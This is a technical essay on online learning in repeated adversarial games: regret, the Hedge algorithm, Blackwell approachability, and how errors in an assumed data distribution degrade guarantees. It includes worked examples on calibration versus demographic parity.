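# Learning in repeated adversarial games when the assumed data distribution is wrong

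## Repeated games, regret and the role of an assumed distribution

In a repeated game, two sides play many rounds while losses add up. In learning theory, one side is the learner, or Player, and the other is Nature, which means everything outside the Player's control, such as an opponent at cards, a market, the weather or the senders of spam. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, contrasts the weather, which is uncertain but not adversarial, with spam filtering, where senders change their messages to get past the filter. A guarantee for the adversarial case covers both, because it holds whatever moves Nature makes.

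Many guarantees in the field are only partly adversarial. They leave Nature free in some respects and assume the rest of the data follows a probability distribution that the Player knows or can estimate. That distribution may describe the information available before each move, how opponents tend to play, or the limits on what an adversary can do. If it is wrong, the guarantee may weaken a little or fail, depending on where the proof uses the distribution.

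### The protocol

In each round t, from 1 to T:

1. A context x_t arrives, that is, information such as a patient's record or the text of a message. Either chance supplies it or Nature chooses it.
2. The Player picks an action a_t and Nature simultaneously picks a move b_t. Both may use the context and the past rounds, and both may randomise.
3. The Player suffers a loss ℓ(a_t, b_t, x_t) between 0 and 1.
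4. The Player receives feedback on the round.

Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021), in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, study a game of this form in which each context is drawn from the same distribution Q, independently of the past. The Player does not know Q and uses estimates of it. The Player sees part of the context, a sensitive attribute, only after moving, while Nature may see it beforehand.

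In the special case of prediction, b_t is the correct label of x_t, a_t is the Player's guess, and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Under full feedback, the Player learns the loss every action would have incurred in that round, while under bandit feedback it learns only the loss of the action it played. An oblivious Nature chooses all its moves before the game starts, whereas an adaptive Nature chooses each move in response to the Player's earlier actions.

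### Regret

No Player can promise a small total loss against an adversary, since Nature may make every action expensive. The usual yardstick is therefore relative. Fix a comparison class F of rules, each of which turns a context into an action. The regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ_t ℓ(a_t, b_t, x_t) − min over f in F of Σ_t ℓ(f(x_t), b_t, x_t),

the Player's total loss minus that of the best single rule in hindsight. Learning means that regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret R_T/T tends to zero. Chzhen and colleagues count payoffs instead of losses, which reverses the sign: their Player wants the corresponding difference to end up at zero or above.

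Regret can be positive even when the Player does nothing wrong, because the best action is chosen in hindsight. Seldin gives the example of K actions whose losses are all fair coin tosses. Every way of playing has an expected total loss of T/2 over T rounds, but the luckiest action finishes below T/2 by an amount of order √(T ln K), so the expected regret is of that order. For random environments, researchers often compare the Player with the action that has the lowest expected loss instead. Seldin calls the difference pseudo-regret, which is zero in the coin example. This benchmark is easier to match, but defining it requires a distribution.

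Regret also holds Nature's moves fixed. It compares the Player's loss with what rule f would have lost on the contexts and moves that actually occurred, even though an adaptive Nature might have moved differently if the Player had followed f from the start.

### Hedge needs no distribution

For a finite class of N rules with full feedback, the Hedge algorithm of Freund and Schapire keeps regret small against any Nature. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) describes the algorithm. Every rule starts with weight 1. In each round, the Player picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. The Player then sees the losses and multiplies the weight of each rule i by e^(−ηℓ_t(i)), where ℓ_t(i) is its loss in round t and η is the learning rate.

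The regret bound takes a few steps. Let L* be the total loss of the best rule and M the Player's total expected loss.

- The sum of the weights starts at N. After T rounds it is at least e^(−ηL*), the weight of the best rule alone.
- In a round where the Player's expected loss is m_t, the sum shrinks at least by the factor e^(−ηm_t + η²/8). This is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1.
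- Together these give e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηM + η²T/8). Taking logarithms, M − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) balances the two terms and gives a regret of at most √((T/2) ln N), as stated in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022). With 100 rules, the bound is about 152 for 10,000 rounds, or 0.015 per round, and about 1,517 for a million rounds, or 0.0015 per round. A Player who does not know T in advance can lower the learning rate over time. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a bound of √(T ln N) for that variant, which holds at every T simultaneously, and notes that no algorithm can achieve worst-case regret of a lower order.

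The derivation uses the range of the losses, the number of rules and the Player's randomisation. It assumes nothing about how contexts arise or how Nature moves, so it does not depend on a data distribution that could be wrong.

### Why anyone assumes one

The Hedge bound contains ln N, so it is infinite for infinite classes, and many natural classes are infinite. One example is the class of threshold rules on the interval from 0 to 1, which has one rule for every threshold θ. The rule answers 1 if x ≥ θ and 0 otherwise. *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) proves with a short construction that a better algorithm would not help either.

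Nature tosses T fair coins before the game. The first context is 0.5, and the first coin determines whether the true threshold lies to its right (label 0) or to its left (label 1). Each later context is the midpoint of the interval that remains, and the next coin determines its label in the same way. If the first two coins give right and then left, the contexts are 0.5, 0.75, 0.625. Each label is a fresh coin toss, so any prediction is wrong with probability one half, and the Player makes T/2 mistakes on average. The intervals are nested, so some threshold fits all the labels, and the expected regret is therefore T/2. Nature does not need to watch the Player. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same sequence, but the labels in its first two rounds are fixed, so the rate of half a mistake per round starts in round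 3.

The general measure behind this example is the Littlestone dimension. It is the largest d for which Nature can present d contexts in a row, choosing each after seeing the previous labels, so that whatever the labels turn out to be, some rule in the class fits them. When some rule in the class fits all the labels, the worst-case number of mistakes equals this dimension up to a constant factor, according to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023). The dimension is infinite for thresholds on [0,1].

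The adversary needs ever finer contexts. After 50 rounds, the remaining interval is about 10⁻¹⁵ wide, and real measurements seldom have that many digits. On a finite grid, the attack must eventually end. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) reduces the case of c possible thresholds to repeatedly splitting a run of c whole numbers in two, and solving that recursion gives a Littlestone dimension of log₂ c, rounded down. The adversary can therefore force 10 mistakes on a grid of 1,024 thresholds and 20 on a grid of about a million. The unlimited number of mistakes in the continuous case is partly an artefact of infinite precision. But the number on a finite grid still grows with the resolution, and in classes with many parameters a fine grid soon contains an enormous number of rules.

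Now suppose the contexts are independent draws from one distribution, and a threshold θ, fixed in advance, determines the labels. The Player predicts with any threshold between the largest context labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The context in round t can cause a mistake only if it falls into this gap, which makes it the closest to θ on its own side among all t contexts so far. The draws are interchangeable, so the latest is the closest on the left with probability at most 1/t, and likewise on the right. The expected number of mistakes over T rounds is therefore at most the sum of 2/t, which is less than 2(1 + ln T). For 10,000 rounds this bound is about 20, compared with 5,000 mistakes for the halving sequence.

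The VC dimension of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but they can never label two points 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so their VC dimension is 1. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, recall that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning from independent draws, while learning against an unrestricted adversary requires a finite Littlestone dimension. Few useful classes have a finite Littlestone dimension. *Online Learning* (2011) used thresholds to motivate a compromise, the smoothed adversary, which chooses contexts freely except for some random noise.

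The argument with the gap requires a common distribution but doesn't require the Player to know it, as other methods do. Suppose the labels are arbitrary, so that perhaps no threshold fits them, and the Player believes that the contexts follow a continuous distribution D. The Player can cut [0,1] into N cells, each with probability 1/N under D, and run Hedge on the N thresholds at the left ends of the cells. Any other threshold, fixed in advance, disagrees with one of these only inside a single cell. If D is right, the expected regret against that threshold is at most √((T/2) ln N) + T/N. The first term bounds Hedge's expected regret against the N thresholds on every sequence, and only the second depends on D being right. With 10,000 rounds and 100 cells, the bound is about 152 + 100. Block and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm for general classes that also begins by building a finite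 net of rules.

### Measuring how wrong a distribution is

Let P be the true distribution of the contexts and Q the assumed one. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities P and Q assign to the same event. With finitely many contexts, it equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all contexts x. The density ratio at x is P(x)/Q(x), or the ratio of the densities at x if contexts are continuous. It measures how many times more likely x is under P than under Q.

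One inequality links TV to losses. For any loss ℓ(x) between 0 and 1,

|E_P ℓ − E_Q ℓ| ≤ TV(P, Q),

where E_P and E_Q are averages under the two distributions. To prove it, write E_P ℓ − E_Q ℓ as the sum over x of ℓ(x)(P(x) − Q(x)). Let A be the set of contexts that P makes likelier than Q does. Dropping the terms outside A can only raise the sum, since they are zero or negative, and so can replacing ℓ(x) by 1 on A. What remains is P(A) − Q(A), which is at most TV(P, Q). Exchanging P and Q gives the other direction, and for continuous contexts integrals take the place of sums. The bound is tight for a loss that equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere.

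As a corollary, if a Player picks the rule that is best under Q and uses it under P, the expected loss exceeds that of the best rule under P by at most 2·TV(P, Q). The factor of 2 arises because evaluating the rules under Q instead of P can misestimate the expected loss of both the chosen rule and the best one, each by up to TV(P, Q).

Take two contexts, A and B. The Player assumes that A makes up 80% of rounds, but the true share is 60%. The TV is 0.2, and the density ratios are 0.75 for A and 2 for B. Two rules are available, with these expected losses:

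| | In context A | In context B | Average under Q (80/20) | Average under P (60/40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule f | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Rule g | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The loss of f rises by 0.16 between the two distributions and that of g by 0.02, both within the limit of 0.2, but their ranking reverses. A Player who trusts Q chooses f and incurs 0.08 more loss per round than necessary, or 800 over 10,000 rounds. The corollary's bound is 0.4 per round, so it holds here but is loose. The mistake depends on the Player having to use one rule for both contexts. A Player who could act like f in A and like g in B would do best under any mixture, and an error in the assumed shares would add no loss.

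The same error can be small in TV but large in density ratio. If Q gives B a probability of 0.001 and P gives it 0.011, the TV is only 0.01 but the ratio is 11. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected values under P and Q then differ by at most 0.01. The ratio matters for a method that divides by the assumed probability of B. If P makes no context more than r times as likely as Q does, then E_P ℓ ≤ r·E_Q ℓ. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) constrains an adversary with this type of limit on the ratio.

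Each of the 100 cells in the grid of thresholds had probability 0.01 under D. If the true distribution is at total variation distance 0.2 from D, one cell may contain as much as 21% of the contexts, and the term T/N can grow from 100 to 2,100. If instead no context is more than three times as likely under the true distribution as under D, no cell contains more than 3% of the contexts and the term is at most 300.

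### Four kinds of error

An assumed distribution can be wrong because of estimation error, misspecification, change during play, or a different distribution at deployment. Only estimation error reliably shrinks with more data.

Estimation error comes from a finite sample. If there are k possible contexts and the Player uses their frequencies over n independent rounds, the expected TV between estimate and truth is at most ½√(k/n). For two contexts, that is about 0.07 after 100 rounds and 0.007 after 10,000. Summing the bound over 10,000 rounds gives about 141, which is of order √T, like Hedge's regret, so a Player who estimates along the way can often tolerate this error. Chzhen and colleagues use estimates that converge in TV to make approachability (steering an average vector payoff towards a target set) work with an unknown Q. Continuous contexts are harder because the observed frequencies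 cover only finitely many points, to which the true distribution gives probability zero, so the TV remains 1 however long the Player observes. The Player then has to assume some shape for the distribution, and that shape may be wrong.

More data do not remove the error caused by misspecification. Suppose the true shares of A and B are 60% and 40%, but the Player's log misses half of all rounds with context B. The recorded share of B converges to 25%, and the TV settles at 0.15. Over 10,000 rounds, the inequality allows a misjudgement of up to 1,500, and this bound grows in proportion to T. Models of the labels can be wrong in the same way. Blanchard describes results that require the average label, given the context, to follow some rule in the Player's class exactly, and calls this the well-specified case.

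If the distribution changes during play, an estimate that was once accurate can become wrong. Suppose the share of A is 80% for 5,000 rounds and 40% for the next 5,000. The frequency of A over all 10,000 rounds is 60%, which was not the true share in any round and is off by 20 percentage points at the end. Discarding old rounds reduces this error but increases sampling error, because fewer observations remain. Blanchard and Kpotufe describe how much the distribution can change by the set of distributions from which Nature may choose in each round. A set with one member gives independent draws, and the set of all distributions gives the unrestricted adversary.

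A different distribution at deployment is a separate problem, because it can occur even if the Player estimated the distribution during play perfectly. The learned rule is then used under the new distribution, often without further feedback, and the record of the game may contain no sign of the difference.

### Small regret and poor performance elsewhere

Regret depends only on the sequence that occurred. If context B never came up, two rules that agree on context A but give opposite answers on B have the same loss, so the Player can have zero regret against both whether the rule it ends up with would be always right or always wrong on B.

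The same thing can happen when every context has appeared. Suppose the Player runs Hedge on the rules f and g from the table for 10,000 rounds, with contexts in the proportions of Q. The regret is at most 59, which is under 0.006 per round. The total loss of f is about 600 lower than that of g, so Hedge ends with nearly all the weight on f. If the Player then deploys this choice under P, its loss per round is 0.08 higher than that of g.

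Continued play with full feedback corrects the choice only slowly. If the contexts switch to the proportions of P after round 10,000, g gains 0.08 per round on f and needs about 7,500 rounds to catch up. With a learning rate set for all 17,500 rounds, the Player follows f for most of those 7,500 rounds and loses over 500 more than g would have. The regret over the whole game is still at most 78, because f and g end with equal total losses and the early rounds, when f was the better rule, count as much as the late ones.

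## How estimation error enters an approachability bound

Approachability extends repeated games from one payoff to several. Round t yields a vector m_t of payoffs, such as the error of a forecast and the difference in treatment between two groups. The Player has a target set C of acceptable vectors and wants the average m̄_T = (m_1 + … + m_T)/T to approach it. C is approachable if the Player has a strategy that makes the distance d_T between m̄_T and C converge to zero with probability one, whatever Nature does.

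Regret is the special case in which component i of the vector is the loss of action i minus the Player's own loss in the same round. The average regret then tends to zero or below exactly when the average vector approaches the set of vectors with no negative components.

### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell proved in 1956 which closed convex sets are approachable. Shimkin (2018), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, states the theorem with two equivalent conditions:

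1. For every mixed action q of Nature, the Player has a mixed action p whose expected payoff vector lies in C.
2. For every half-space that contains C (all points on one side of a flat boundary), the Player has one mixed action that keeps the expected payoff in the half-space against every move of Nature.

The first condition is easy to check because the Player moves second. For regret, a Player who knows q plays the action with the lowest expected loss, so no component of the expected payoff is negative. Under the second condition the Player moves first, but the expected payoff only has to lie in a half-space. Measuring payoffs along the direction perpendicular to the half-space's boundary reduces each one to a single number, so the order of moves does not matter, by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

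Telgarsky (2011) explains in *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory* that the order of play does matter for other convex sets. Suppose there are two actions, and Nature decides which one has loss 1 and which one has loss 0. If the Player puts probability p on the first action and Nature gives that action loss 1, the expected vector is (1 − p, −p). If Nature gives the second action loss 1, it is (p − 1, p). The first vector has no negative component only if p = 0, and the second only if p = 1. No mixed action is therefore sure to reach the target in a single round whichever choice Nature makes, but the average over many rounds can approach it.

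Blackwell's strategy uses the second condition. After round t, the Player finds c_t, the point of C nearest to the average m̄_t. If the two points differ, the Player draws a boundary through c_t, perpendicular to the line from c_t to m̄_t, that separates C from m̄_t. The Player then chooses a mixed action that keeps the next expected payoff on C's side of the boundary, which pulls the average back toward C. The distance between the average and C shrinks at the rate 1/√T.

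### Contexts from an unknown distribution

In the game of Chzhen and colleagues, each context is a pair (x_t, s_t) drawn from the true but unknown distribution Q. The Player sees the sensitive attribute s_t, such as group membership, only after moving.

A mixed action is now a family of mixed actions, one p^x for each context x, and Nature has a similar family q. The expected payoff of two families is

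m(p, q; Q) = Σ Q(x, s) · m(p^x, q^(x,s), x, s),

with the sum over all pairs (x, s). If Nature does not see s, its mixed action depends on x alone. Theorem 1 of Chzhen and colleagues gives the approachability condition: for every family q there must be a family p with m(p, q; Q) in C. This is Blackwell's first condition with an average over contexts.

The condition contains the true Q, so a Player who does not know Q can approach the same sets as one who does, provided the Player can estimate Q fast enough. If the condition fails, Nature can repeat one fixed family that keeps the average payoff at least some distance α > 0 away from C in the limit, even if the Player knows Q.

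The Player's strategy does change. After round t the Player forms an estimate Q̂_t from the contexts seen so far and chooses the next family p to solve

min over p, max over q of ⟨m̄_t − c_t, m(p, q; Q̂_t)⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which here measures how far the expected payoff points away from the target. If the Player knows the payoff function and the target, the estimate affects the strategy only through this minimax problem.

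Assumption 1 says how fast the estimates must improve:

Σ (1/t) · √E[TV²(Q̂_t, Q)] < ∞, summed over all rounds t.

The assumption holds if the error falls like any power of t, however small the exponent. Chzhen and colleagues note that even a squared error of order 1/ln³ t is enough. A Player with exactly this squared error would still have a TV error of about 0.019 after a million rounds. A permanent error violates the assumption because the sum of 1/t is infinite.

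### Deriving the bound

Let M be an upper bound on the length of the payoff vectors and K an upper bound on the squared distance between a payoff vector and a point c_t. The derivation has four steps.

**The geometry of one round.** The point c_t lies in C, so d_{t+1} is at most the distance between the new average and c_t. Writing the new average as a mixture of the old average and the new payoff, and squaring, gives

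(t+1)² d_{t+1}² ≤ t² d_t² + K + 2t ⟨m̄_t − c_t, m_{t+1} − c_t⟩.

If the Player knows Q, the approachability condition and the minimax theorem imply that the expected value of the last term is at most zero. The quantity t² d_t² then grows by at most K per round in expectation, so E[d_T²] ≤ K/T.

**A Player who estimates Q.** The Player chooses the family p that is best against the worst q under Q̂_t, but the contexts follow Q. The first step in bounding the last term is to evaluate the families that the two sides actually play, using Q̂_t in place of Q. This substitution adds at most 2M · d_t · TV(Q̂_t, Q). The factor is 2M because the basic inequality gives an error of at most one TV for quantities between 0 and 1, while a payoff measured along a fixed direction can range from −M to M.

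The Player solved the minimax problem under Q̂_t, so the expected inner product under Q̂_t is at most the minimax value under Q̂_t. That value exceeds the minimax value under Q by at most 2M · d_t · TV(Q̂_t, Q), and the approachability condition ensures that the minimax value under Q is at most zero. Switching from Q̂_t to Q in the expected inner product adds at most another 2M · d_t · TV(Q̂_t, Q), so the expected inner product under Q is at most 4M · d_t · TV(Q̂_t, Q).

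**Adding up the rounds.** Let U_t = t · √E[d_t²] and δ_t = 4M · √E[TV²(Q̂_t, Q)]. Taking expectations and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

U_{t+1}² ≤ U_t² + K + 2δ_t U_t ≤ (U_t + δ_t)² + K.

By induction, U_T ≤ √(KT) + δ_1 + … + δ_{T−1}. Dividing by T yields the bound:

√E[d_T²] ≤ √(K/T) + 4M · (1/T) Σ √E[TV²(Q̂_t, Q)], summed from t = 1 to T − 1.

The first term comes from sampling and is present even if the Player knows Q. The second is 4M times the average TV error of all estimates used during the game, so poor early estimates still add to the bound, but with a weight that falls like 1/T.

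### Linear, not square-root, loss

Theorem 1 as published omits the square root on the left of this bound, giving E[d_T²]. The proof in the appendix shows that the left side should be √E[d_T²], because the recursion bounds this quantity and a later step squares the right-hand side to bound E[d_T²].

Both sides of the bound have the same units, provided K is a squared distance. The proof uses K that way, although the theorem describes it as a distance. If the Player measures all payoffs in cents instead of euros, distances grow by a factor of 100 and squared distances by 10,000. The right-hand side grows by a factor of 100, so it can only bound a distance.

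The correction affects how much the Player loses to a wrong distribution. With M = 1 and a permanent TV error of 0.01, the published version would bound the long-run squared distance by 0.04, and so the distance by 0.2. The corrected version bounds the long-run distance itself by 0.04. Halving the estimation error halves its share of this bound, whereas under the published version the error would have to fall to a quarter for the same effect.

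### The size of the loss

Take M = 1 and a target inside the unit ball. Two points in that ball are at most 2 apart, so K = 4. The table gives the two terms of the bound for four kinds of estimate.

| TV error after t rounds | Sampling term, T = 10,000 | Error term, T = 10,000 | Total, T = 10,000 | Total, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Q known) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1/√t | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
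| 1/t^(1/5) | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 permanently | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

An error of 1/√t makes the bound five times as large at every T but leaves the rate unchanged. After 10,000 rounds, the permanent error looks small compared with that of the slow estimate, but after a million rounds it makes up 99% of the total in its row.

These are upper limits, and the Player may do better. But the permanent term is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose there is one context x and a hidden attribute s with three values, which occur in 50%, 25% and 25% of rounds. The Player assumes 50%, 30% and 20%, so the TV is 0.05. The payoff is a single number, the target is an average of zero or less, and the Player has two actions:

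| | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | True average | Average the Player expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Action 2 | 0.38 | −1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Playing only action 1 would reach the target, but whenever the average payoff is above zero, the Player picks action 2 because 0.09 looks better than 0.10. The average payoff then tends to 0.19, just below the limit of 0.20, so the constant 4 in the bound can't be much smaller in general.

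The Player could detect this error, since action 2 yields 0.19 per round instead of the expected 0.09, but the strategy does not use that comparison. A wrong estimate can also be harmless if it leaves the choice of action unchanged. If the 0.38 payoff in the table were 0.5, action 2 would have an expected average of 0.15, and the Player would choose action 1 despite the same TV error.

Theorem 1 also bounds the probability that the distance exceeds a given level at any time after round T. This bound is much looser. For a level of 0.1, one of its terms falls below 5% only after about four billion rounds, because the proof replaces a TV error with 1, the largest possible value. Keeping an error of 1/√t at that step brings the whole bound below 5% after about 370,000 rounds.

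### Finite and continuous contexts

When there are k possible pairs (x, s), the Player can use observed frequencies as the estimate. Their expected TV error is at most ½√(k/t), and the same limit holds for the root mean square of the error. With four pairs, for example from two contexts and two groups, this gives the 1/√t in the table. The error term of the approachability bound is then at most about 4M√(k/T). After 10,000 rounds with M = 1, this limit is 0.4 for 100 pairs and 1.3 for 1,000 pairs. The second value is a weak guarantee, because the distance being bounded cannot exceed 2.

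Frequencies fail for continuous contexts, so Chzhen and colleagues use density estimation, in which the Player spreads each observation over its neighbourhood. This works if the density meets mild regularity conditions. They cite a TV error of order t^(−1/5) when x is a single real number. If the constant is 1, the error term falls to 0.08 only after about 950 million rounds, compared with 10,000 rounds for the four pairs. Both estimates satisfy Assumption 1, which guarantees convergence but not within a useful time.

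However, the Player needs only Q's conditional distribution of s given x. Both sides can choose separately for each x, so the minimax problem splits into one problem per context. Errors in the estimated frequency of each x therefore have no effect, provided the Player solves the problem for every x, including those with an estimated probability of zero. The full TV in Theorem 1 still counts these errors.

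Estimating the probability of a group at a given x is often easier than estimating the whole distribution of x, though it also requires some smoothness when x is continuous. If the Player sees s before moving, nothing is left to estimate, and the strategy, like Hedge, needs no distribution. This argument applies when neither the payoff function nor the target involves Q, which is not the case for some fairness criteria.

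### Targets that depend on the distribution

Suppose the Player forecasts the probability of a yes/no outcome b_t, choosing from a grid of N values, and there are two groups, 0 and 1. Chzhen and colleagues combine two criteria:

- Group-wise calibration requires that, within each group, outcomes match forecasts. For each group and each forecast value, take the difference between forecasts and outcomes, averaged over the group's rounds with zero for rounds that had another forecast. The calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of all these averages.
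- Demographic parity requires similar average forecasts for both groups. The parity gap is the difference between the two averages.

Both criteria divide by γ_0 and γ_1, the groups' shares of all rounds, which the Player does not know. Chzhen and colleagues leave the payoffs undivided and move the shares into the target set. For parity, this set becomes the pairs (u, v) with |u/γ_0 − v/γ_1| ≤ δ, where δ is the tolerated gap. The Player now knows the payoff function but not the target set.

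Theorem 2 extends the approachability result to this case. The Player computes a new estimate of the target after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes 14 updates in 10,000 rounds, and aims at each estimate until the next update. The condition for approachability is unchanged, but the theorem also assumes that the estimated sets are closed and convex, that their distance from the true target shrinks fast enough, and that the estimate after round 2^r contains the true target with probability at least 1 − 1/(2 · 2^r).

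The last requirement matters because the Player must be able to force payoffs into every half-space that contains the estimated set. The Player can do this if the estimated set contains the true target, since each of those half-spaces then contains the true target too. If the estimate leaves out part of the true target, the Player may be aiming at a set that no strategy can approach.

Chzhen and colleagues meet the requirement by enlarging the estimated set with two safety margins, one for the estimated shares and one for the estimated TV between the groups. If both margins are 0.01 and the groups are equally large, the parity condition loosens by 0.2. If one group makes up only 10% of rounds, it loosens by about 0.56, because the margins are also divided by γ_0 · γ_1. The margins can shrink as more data arrive, which helps if the estimates converge to the right values, but if a misspecified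 estimate converges to a wrong value, shrinking the margins can eventually exclude the true target.

### Calibration against demographic parity

Let Q⁰ and Q¹ be the distributions of x in the two groups. The TV between them measures how much x reveals about the group, and it determines which combinations of calibration error ε and parity gap δ the Player can guarantee. If Nature does not see the group, Proposition 3 of Chzhen and colleagues gives, for any τ between 0 and 1 that the Player chooses,

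δ = τ · TV(Q⁰, Q¹) and ε = (1 − τ) · TV(Q⁰, Q¹),

up to a rounding error of 1/N in ε. The two numbers always add up to the TV.

The lower limit follows from the triangle inequality. Nature can produce the outcome 1 in every context that is at least as common in group 1 as in group 0, and the outcome 0 in every other context. The groups' average outcomes then differ by TV(Q⁰, Q¹). This difference is at most the gap between the two groups' average forecasts plus the gap between each group's average forecast and its average outcome. The first gap is at most δ and the other two sum to at most ε, so ε + δ ≥ TV(Q⁰, Q¹).

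For example, let context A make up 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, and context B the rest. The TV is 0.6. The outcome is always 0 in A and always 1 in B. Ignoring rounding, three ways of forecasting give:

| Forecast | Calibration error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in A and 1 in B | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 in every round | 0.6 | 0 |
| A fair coin decides between these two | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Now suppose the Player estimates the TV at 0.4 and wants an even trade-off, τ = ½. The Player then aims for a calibration error and a parity gap of 0.2 each. Their sum, 0.4, is less than the true TV, so the target is unattainable. If the Player keeps the parity gap at 0.2, Nature can hold the calibration error at 0.4 or more, twice the intended value. Playing more rounds does not help. Neither theorem guarantees that the Player at least reaches one of the best attainable combinations of the two quantities.

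An overestimate is safer. With an estimate of 0.8, the Player would aim for 0.4 on each criterion, which is attainable but less strict than the 0.3 it could achieve.

The direction of the error depends on its source. If the Player estimates the TV from the observed frequencies, sampling noise tends to raise the estimate. For example, two groups with identical distributions, spread evenly over 100 contexts, will show a TV of about 0.5 with 100 observations each. Merging contexts lowers the TV because it leaves fewer events to distinguish the groups. A Player who records x too coarsely may therefore converge to an underestimate while Nature still uses the finer contexts.

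The trade-off is worse if Nature sees the group. Nature can then produce the outcome 1 for everyone in group 0 and 0 for everyone in group 1, so the average outcomes differ by 1. Proposition 2 gives ε = 1 − τ · TV(Q⁰, Q¹), again up to 1/N, with the same δ, so ε and δ now add up to 1. In the example, a parity gap of 0.2 would come with a calibration error of at least 0.8. A Player who wrongly assumes that Nature does not see the group makes a larger mistake than one who misjudges the TV by 0.2.

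The overlap between the groups also determines whether the Player can have no regret within each group. Chzhen and colleagues show that this is possible if no context x occurs in both groups, and give an example where any overlap prevents it. In the example, one action has payoff 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, and the other action does the reverse. The Player has to choose the same mixed action for both groups whenever they share a context, so the average payoffs within the two groups fall short of their maxima by at least 1 − TV(Q⁰, Q¹) in total. Any overlap therefore makes the target unapproachable, but the unavoidable shortfall grows gradually with the overlap. If the Player assumes no overlap and the true TV is 0.95, the shortfall is only 0.05.

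### Opponents who use only some of their moves

The lower limit in Proposition 3 comes from a Nature that exploits the difference between the groups as fully as possible, though a real opponent may not do so. In opportunistic approachability, which Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin introduced in 2014, the Player aims to benefit from such restraint without knowing about it in advance.

The Player starts with a response function, which assigns a preferred answer p*(ℓ) to each opponent move ℓ. Suppose all the opponent's moves lie in a convex set R. The Player should then approach S(R), the convex hull of the payoffs from answering each ℓ in R with p*(ℓ). A smaller R gives a smaller and therefore better target. If R contains all possible moves, the guarantee is the ordinary worst-case one.

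The original method answers calibrated forecasts of the opponent's moves. With standard forecasting algorithms, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension of the opponent's move set. Marinov, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability*, avoid the forecasts by dividing the game into L epochs of equal length:

1. At the start of an epoch, an outer learning algorithm chooses a direction in the space of payoffs.
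2. During the epoch, an inner algorithm chooses the Player's actions so as to keep the payoff along that direction low.
3. At the end of the epoch, the Player computes the average of the opponent's moves in it and the payoff from answering that average with p*.
4. The outer algorithm uses the difference between the Player's average payoff and this reference payoff to choose the next direction.

The third step removes the need to know R. An average of moves from a convex set lies in the same set, so the reference payoff always lies in S(R). The distance from S(R) is therefore at most the sum of the average regrets of the inner and outer algorithms. These regrets are of order n/√(T/L) and 1/√L, respectively, where n is the dimension of the Player's action set. Choosing L = √T/n makes both of order √n · T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

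For 10,000 rounds, T^(−1/4) is 0.1, while the T^(−1/2) rate of ordinary approachability gives 0.01. A second algorithm by Marinov and colleagues achieves T^(−1/3), or about 0.05, but its computing time may be exponential in n. They reach T^(−1/2) if the payoff is a single number or the opponent's moves have at most two dimensions. In the second case, the Player treats the convex hull of all moves so far as R and accepts some loss whenever a new move falls outside it. In two dimensions, these losses total at most order √T. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can achieve this rate in higher dimensions.

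Some dependence on the dimension is unavoidable. In the lower bound of Marinov and colleagues, the opponent uses a new coordinate in each of the first n rounds and chooses its sign at random. The Player cannot predict the signs, so its expected payoff is 0. In hindsight, the opponent's n moves span a set R whose only target payoff is 1, so after n rounds the Player is still at distance 1 from the target on average.

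A restriction may also hold only most of the time. A single unusual move enlarges R and therefore the target, which can make the guarantee much weaker. Marinov and colleagues therefore also consider convex sets that contain all but a fraction ε of the moves, which adds a term of order (εn)^(1/3) to their bound. For n = 1 and ignoring constants, this term is 0.1 if one move in 1,000 is an exception and 0.22 if one in 100 is. Because of the cube root, even a small ε can weaken the bound considerably, whereas the loss from a wrong Q is linear in TV.

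It would not be enough to require that the moves lie close to R on average, because p* can jump. In their counterexample, the payoff is p · ℓ, and the Player's intended answer p* is −1 when ℓ is below 1 and +1 when ℓ is 1 or more. An opponent who always plays exactly 1 is arbitrarily close both to a set just below 1 and to a set just above 1. The target payoff is near −1 for the first set and near +1 for the second, so no average payoff is close to both.

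Marinov and colleagues name the conflicting fairness criteria of Chzhen and colleagues as an application. In the example with a true TV of 0.6, the Player's target of 0.2 for each criterion is unattainable in the worst case. It becomes attainable if Nature always keeps the two groups' expected outcomes within 0.4 of each other. The Player can then toss a coin to choose between forecasting the true probability in each context and forecasting one group's overall average, which yields at most 0.2 on both criteria. The outcome rules that satisfy this limit form a convex set, as the method requires.

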